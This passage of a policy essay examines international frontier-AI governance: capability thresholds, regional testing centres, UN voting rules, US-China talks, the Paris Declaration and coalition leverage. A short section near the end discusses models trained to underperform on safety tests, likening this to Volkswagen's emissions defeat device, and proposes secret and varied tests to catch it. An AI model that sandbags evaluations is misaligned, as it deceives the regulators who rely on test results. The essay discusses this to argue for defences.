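An off switch would give a small state some control over systems it had bought. But it wouldn't stop an agent run by a customer in another country, because Barbados would have no contract with that customer. It also wouldn't work on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. If hospitals depended on the model, the government might be afraid to use the switch. For the hacked bank, liability is the better remedy, provided a Barbadian court's judgment can be enforced where the laboratory keeps its money.

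Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse its terms and lose almost nothing. Refusing the same terms from the whole Caribbean would be harder, and refusing them from Africa harder still. Macron similarly argued in his message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call on AI security before they can enter a market. Countries that buy together could require developers to let a regional centre test each model before they buy it.

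### Computing power, test results and people

Pooled GPUs would help countries adapt and test open-weight models and keep sensitive data at home. They would help much less with inspecting closed models, which run on the developer's servers.

Testing is also cheap compared with training. The proposed cyber threshold depends on ten runs of a simulated attack, each using up to 100 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, all ten runs would cost at most $10,000, which almost any government could afford. But most governments lack permission to test models before release and people who can interpret the results.

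Access to evaluations should therefore come before computing power. A framework could name regional testing centres among the "trusted actors" that receive sensitive details under the Seoul commitments, subject to the same security rules as other readers of the restricted annex. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration that called for a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons" of tools, benchmarks and good practice, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. Regulators could learn from the commons how to run a test, but they would still need access to a model to run it on.

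Regional centres could build on an existing UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, which has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A few of these could specialise in testing, since it would be wasteful for every country to train its own team. Each could run the common tests in its region's languages, add tests covering local scams and hospital systems, and publish how the results differ from those in English.

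Native speakers would have to write or check these tests. If a question about making poison is so badly translated that a model can't understand it, the model will fail to answer, and the tester may mistake this for a working safeguard. The UN Panel estimates that over 1,000 of the world's 7,000 or more languages now have the digital and social foundations to be included in AI systems. The centres could start with the most widely spoken of these.

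The framework also has to fund the experts and staff that countries need to take part. The June 2025 draft only encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to fund travel for participants from developing countries. Voluntary funding can stop, and an expert whose trip is paid for by an AI developer has an interest to declare. Compulsory contributions would be a better source of funding, and should cover experts' working time as well as their flights. A delegate from a small island may be handling AI, fisheries and trade in the same week, and might gain more from a full-time assistant than from another conference. Bąk and colleagues add that a country needs trained judges, auditors and procurement officials before it can enforce anything.

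Each draft of the framework should appear in all six official UN languages, and the comment period should start only when the last translation is out. Participants in drafting the EU's Code had two weeks to comment on the first draft, a tight deadline even for people reading in their own language.

### Who gets a vote?

None of these remedies gives a country any power over the final decision. A two-thirds vote of all 193 UN members requires 129 countries, so the bloc of 134 developing countries could adopt a threshold even if every other country opposed it. The United States would probably ignore a threshold adopted over its objection. Under a consensus rule, any one government could block a threshold, and the countries with the most to lose from a strict one would have the strongest reason to do so.

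The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind every member state that doesn't reject them within a set period. An AI framework could adopt thresholds by a two-thirds majority, apply the same opt-out rule, and require any country that opts out to publish its reasons. Small states would have a real vote on the thresholds, though a country with frontier developers could still refuse them.

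Governments should vote only on how much risk to tolerate and what action to take, not on the probability of an epidemic, because that is a question of fact.

### Would wider membership slow everything down?

Large negotiations can be very slow. Berliner Zeitung reported that governments in Geneva had just extended their talks on autonomous weapons until 2028. A framework that required 193 countries to sign before anyone could restrict a dangerous model would be useless in an emergency.

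But small groups can fail to agree too. The first UN expert group on cyberspace had only 15 members and produced no agreed report, and a later group of 25 ended in deadlock in 2017. Rivalry between major powers and the need for consensus hindered agreement more than group size did.

The framework could also separate slow decisions from fast ones. About once a year, all countries would vote on thresholds drafted by a small group with rotating regional seats. When a model crossed a threshold, the agreed action would follow without another vote. This makes wide participation in setting the thresholds more important, because countries would have no time to object once one was crossed.

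### Would governments protect themselves?

A government that uses AI to watch its critics has a reason to keep surveillance off the list of harms, and with enough allies it may succeed. This is the best argument for the richer countries' position in the Panel negotiations, and it is why governments should not be able to edit the scientific text. The Panel could then keep reporting on surveillance even if governments decided not to regulate it.

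Any government can have something to hide, not only poor or authoritarian ones. A government that hosts a frontier developer may want to soften a finding about that company's models. The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, which suits the leading military powers at least as much as it suits other countries. Keeping small states out would not reduce either problem.

Publicity would help with both. The framework should record how each country voted on every harm and threshold, and why. Bąk and colleagues suggest learning from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members review each other's human rights records in turn. The state under review can decline any recommendation, but it must answer in public and face the same questions in the next round. In an AI version, countries could ask each government which models it restricts, which incidents it has reported and how it uses AI on its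 own people.

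## Will the leading powers take part, and does the framework work without them?

The United States and China host most frontier AI developers, so a threshold they ignore will protect few people, even if every small country votes for it. Both governments say they want to reduce severe AI risks, but neither has agreed to a shared threshold, and they object to different parts of an international framework.

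### What Washington objects to

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of the UN Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel*. She said AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". Her quoted objections are about who should govern AI, not how dangerous it is.

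At home, the US government prefers voluntary arrangements, although it ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June 2026 Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The scheme concentrates on cybersecurity, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website.

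On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and news reports mention no threshold.

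In November Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi Jinping would draw up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about their content or timing.

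The United States joins groups of countries when the subject suits it. According to The National, an Emirati newspaper, it signed the San Francisco Declaration in mid-November with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries, promising to protect sensitive AI technology and supply chains. So the administration will discuss limits with China and sign texts that protect its technology, but it rejects rules from a body in which it has one of 193 votes. It might accept a framework in which international experts publish the evidence and each government adopts the threshold under its own law.

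### What Beijing objects to

China voted for the Panel, and Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though it said in May that it was speeding up work on one. It does have technical frameworks for frontier risks. One from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for systems trained with roughly 10^26 operations, according to GCSP's article. Another, by the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety group Concordia, requires developers to test for extreme-risk capabilities before release.

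Senior Chinese experts are much less willing to slow down. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes their response to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of those companies, at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

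Someone in Beijing might understandably think that a slowdown would protect an American lead, though neither Amodei nor Altman said so outright in the reported remarks. Both men run leading American companies, and a general pause would preserve the current ranking. On 12 November, China Daily complained in an editorial that Washington was calling for AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

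A capability threshold partly addresses this suspicion. If American companies are ahead, they will reach the threshold first and have to stop or add safeguards while their Chinese rivals catch up. The threshold would therefore burden the leader more, which might make China more willing to accept it and the United States less willing.

Some Chinese experts already support thresholds. In November the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026). Its contributors include Gong and staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing before deployment, "with capability thresholds set in advance", and keeping the option to shut a system down. It also calls for countries to coordinate verification, so that outsiders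 can check whether developers keep their safety commitments. The report does not represent any government's position, and its summary gives no numerical levels.

GCSP's article argues that the major powers are converging on four catastrophic risks, which the Safety Report, the UN Panel and the EU also list. It adds that South Korea's law and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress identify frontier models by a compute threshold close to TC260's. The article promotes a report that calls for a global compact, so it may overstate the agreement. Even if it is right, the powers agree only on which harms matter and which models to examine, not yet on what level of danger requires action.

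### An incident channel without a definition of "incident"

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round of talks in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

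The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered the attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him and an investor who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. Lee Jae-min, a law professor in Seoul, also finds it unclear which incidents would trigger a notification, but thinks emergency communication may be the minimum that rival powers can agree on. Gong wants the two sides to align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report. They could start from the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues proposed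 in April.

A channel can also fail when it matters most. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* (UA.News). The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no written statement that included this.

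Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, no outlet seems to have reported that the round took place. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear, so governments can't yet count on either.

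### What the Paris Declaration promises

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, also known as the Paris Call, came out of a meeting that Emmanuel Macron held largely by video. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Some of its promises are much stronger than others.

| Who | Promise | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | "are committed to" |
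| Everyone | Publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format | "agree to" |
| Everyone | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | "commit to" |
| Developers | Disclose what models can do, their limits and their known risks | "commit to" |
| Developers | Support testing by independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
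| Developers | Build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training | "commit to" |
| Governments | Make clear in law who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | "recognize the need" |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | "commit to" |
| Everyone | Share timely information on serious incidents and warning signs | "recognize the value" |

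The declaration does not use the word "threshold". Developers promise to be able to shut down a model but not to do so at any particular point, and governments don't promise to require a shutdown. The commitment on national standards is only as strong as those standards, and some countries have none. Libnanews (2026) adds that the French presidency did not specify a timetable or sanctions. The declaration could still help with thresholds, because governments need comparable test results before they can apply the same limit.

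The lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list matches the list of countries that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan says took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories. Those three states could also have joined at a different time, since the declaration stayed open.

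Both lists of companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Stanciuc adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI to the nine on the Dutch list. Google, Meta and China did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although Bessent took part, so Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted commitments that their own government did not. Al Bayan reported that the list of participants included no official EU representative.

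### Britain's turn at the G20

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI central to its discussions and advance international standards, according to Libnanews. The United States and China are both members, so British officials could present a draft threshold to both governments, which the Paris group cannot do. But the G20 works by consensus, its declarations aren't binding, and Burnham's announced plans do not mention thresholds.

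A realistic goal for the presidency would be a common test for one harm, with each government publishing its threshold, the test result that would make it act. Cyber attacks are the obvious harm to start with because Washington and Beijing both fear them and a test already exists. If either declined to publish a threshold, other governments could still publish theirs.

### What a coalition could do alone

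A coalition without either power could first use access to its markets as leverage over developers. The EU already has legal powers over developers that sell there. A company will meet a coalition's conditions if doing so costs less than leaving its market. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $40 billion a year, 15% of it from the coalition's markets. Leaving would cost $6 billion a year, so the developer would accept tests that cost $1 billion a year but not a restriction on all its customers that cost $10 billion.

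A coalition should bargain for safer models and keep exclusion as a threat. In the invented epidemic example, a model caused 100 expected deaths a year with safeguards that stopped 90% of attempts. If the coalition blocked the model at its borders and this stopped 15% of attempts, 85 expected deaths would remain, and an epidemic that started elsewhere could still reach the coalition's own people. If it used the same leverage to have the developer strengthen its safeguards so they stopped 99% of attempts worldwide, 10 would remain.

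Companies may withhold their products from the Netherlands rather than comply. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing uncertain regulation. The US government may also retaliate, since Trump threatened in 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The Netherlands has more leverage than the size of its market suggests, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding those machines from American chipmakers or their suppliers would start a trade war with an ally.

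Shared testing needs less cooperation. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a coalition's institutes can test those models without the Chinese government's permission. They can test closed American models once they are on sale, but need the developer's consent to test them earlier. When seeking consent from companies that signed the Paris text, the institutes can cite the promise in it.

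The coalition could also publish a record of each developer's test results, what it promised to do and what it did. Hospitals and insurers could use this record to choose suppliers, and investors could use it too. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market in November, and The National reports that its prospectus acknowledged risks from cyber attacks, biological weapons and systems escaping human control. A listed company that ignored a published threshold might have to explain itself to its shareholders.

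### How far the mine ban is a precedent

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, China and Russia have never joined. Members have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and over 40 countries have stopped making them. American policy also moved towards the treaty at times. Barack Obama limited the use of these mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted those limits, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022. The treaty was not the only reason for this restraint, since American forces had hardly used such mines since 1991.

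The mine ban treaty suggests that a clear public standard can influence governments that reject it, but AI differs from mines in an important way. A country that destroyed its own mines made people safer whatever other countries did. If the Paris states gave up every dangerous model they could build, the danger would hardly change, because most notable models come from the United States and China. Mines were also cheap, old weapons that many armies could do without, whereas both powers see AI as central to their economic and military strength.

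Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Countries might abandon an AI threshold in the same way if they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The coalition should therefore expect to influence how developers test and release their models, but not to stop a race between the two powers.

### Racing to just below the line

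Even if both powers join the framework, developers might build models that stay just under a published threshold. Companies have responded this way to other regulatory thresholds. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines French labour rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and finds an unusually large number of firms with just under 50.

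Aiming just below the threshold does no harm if the threshold is right and the test is accurate, because the government has decided to tolerate models at that level. It can be dangerous if either is wrong. In the epidemic example, the threshold was a 0.06 chance of producing the weapon. If a test can understate a model's ability by a third, a model that scores 0.059 may really be at about 0.089. If a margin of safety moves the line to 0.04, developers will aim for 0.039 instead, and the true figure will be at most 0.0585 (0.039 divided by two thirds), which is still below 0.06. Developers will still aim just below the line, but this is safe as long as the test is no worse than assumed.

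A margin also helps honest developers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the Hong Kong forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

Developers could also train a model to fail the test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and fully switched on the emission controls only then. A West Virginia University team exposed the gap in 2014 by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI evaluators could similarly vary the tasks, keep some secret, and retest models after release under the conditions in which customers use them. These checks would still miss some deliberate underperformance, so developers should also face penalties if investigators later find that they concealed a result.

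Graded responses also weaken the incentive to stop just short of a threshold. If a developer has to add a few safeguards at 0.02 and more at 0.04, it gains little by staying just below either.

### Governments that would rather not know

A government might avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, because the finding would oblige it to act against a valuable company. The Obama administration faced a similar choice in July 2013, when the Egyptian army removed the elected president. American law cut off most aid to a government that had taken power in a military coup, and Egypt was receiving about $1.5 billion a year. The administration decided that the law did not require it to determine whether a coup had taken place, and it never made that determination.

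An AI framework could close this gap by not leaving the finding to the host government. Any accredited testing centre could run the common test and would publish the result on a fixed date, even if a government objected. If a developer refused access, the framework would treat its model as having crossed the threshold until a test showed otherwise. The host government could still decline to act, but it would have to explain why in public. Washington and Beijing would probably both resist the rule on refused access, so a coalition might have to apply it first in its own markets.

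Rivalry can help, because each power has a motive to examine the other's models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found them much easier to hijack than American ones. But a rival's testers also have reasons to exaggerate, so a centre in a third country should repeat the test before anyone concludes that a model has crossed a threshold.
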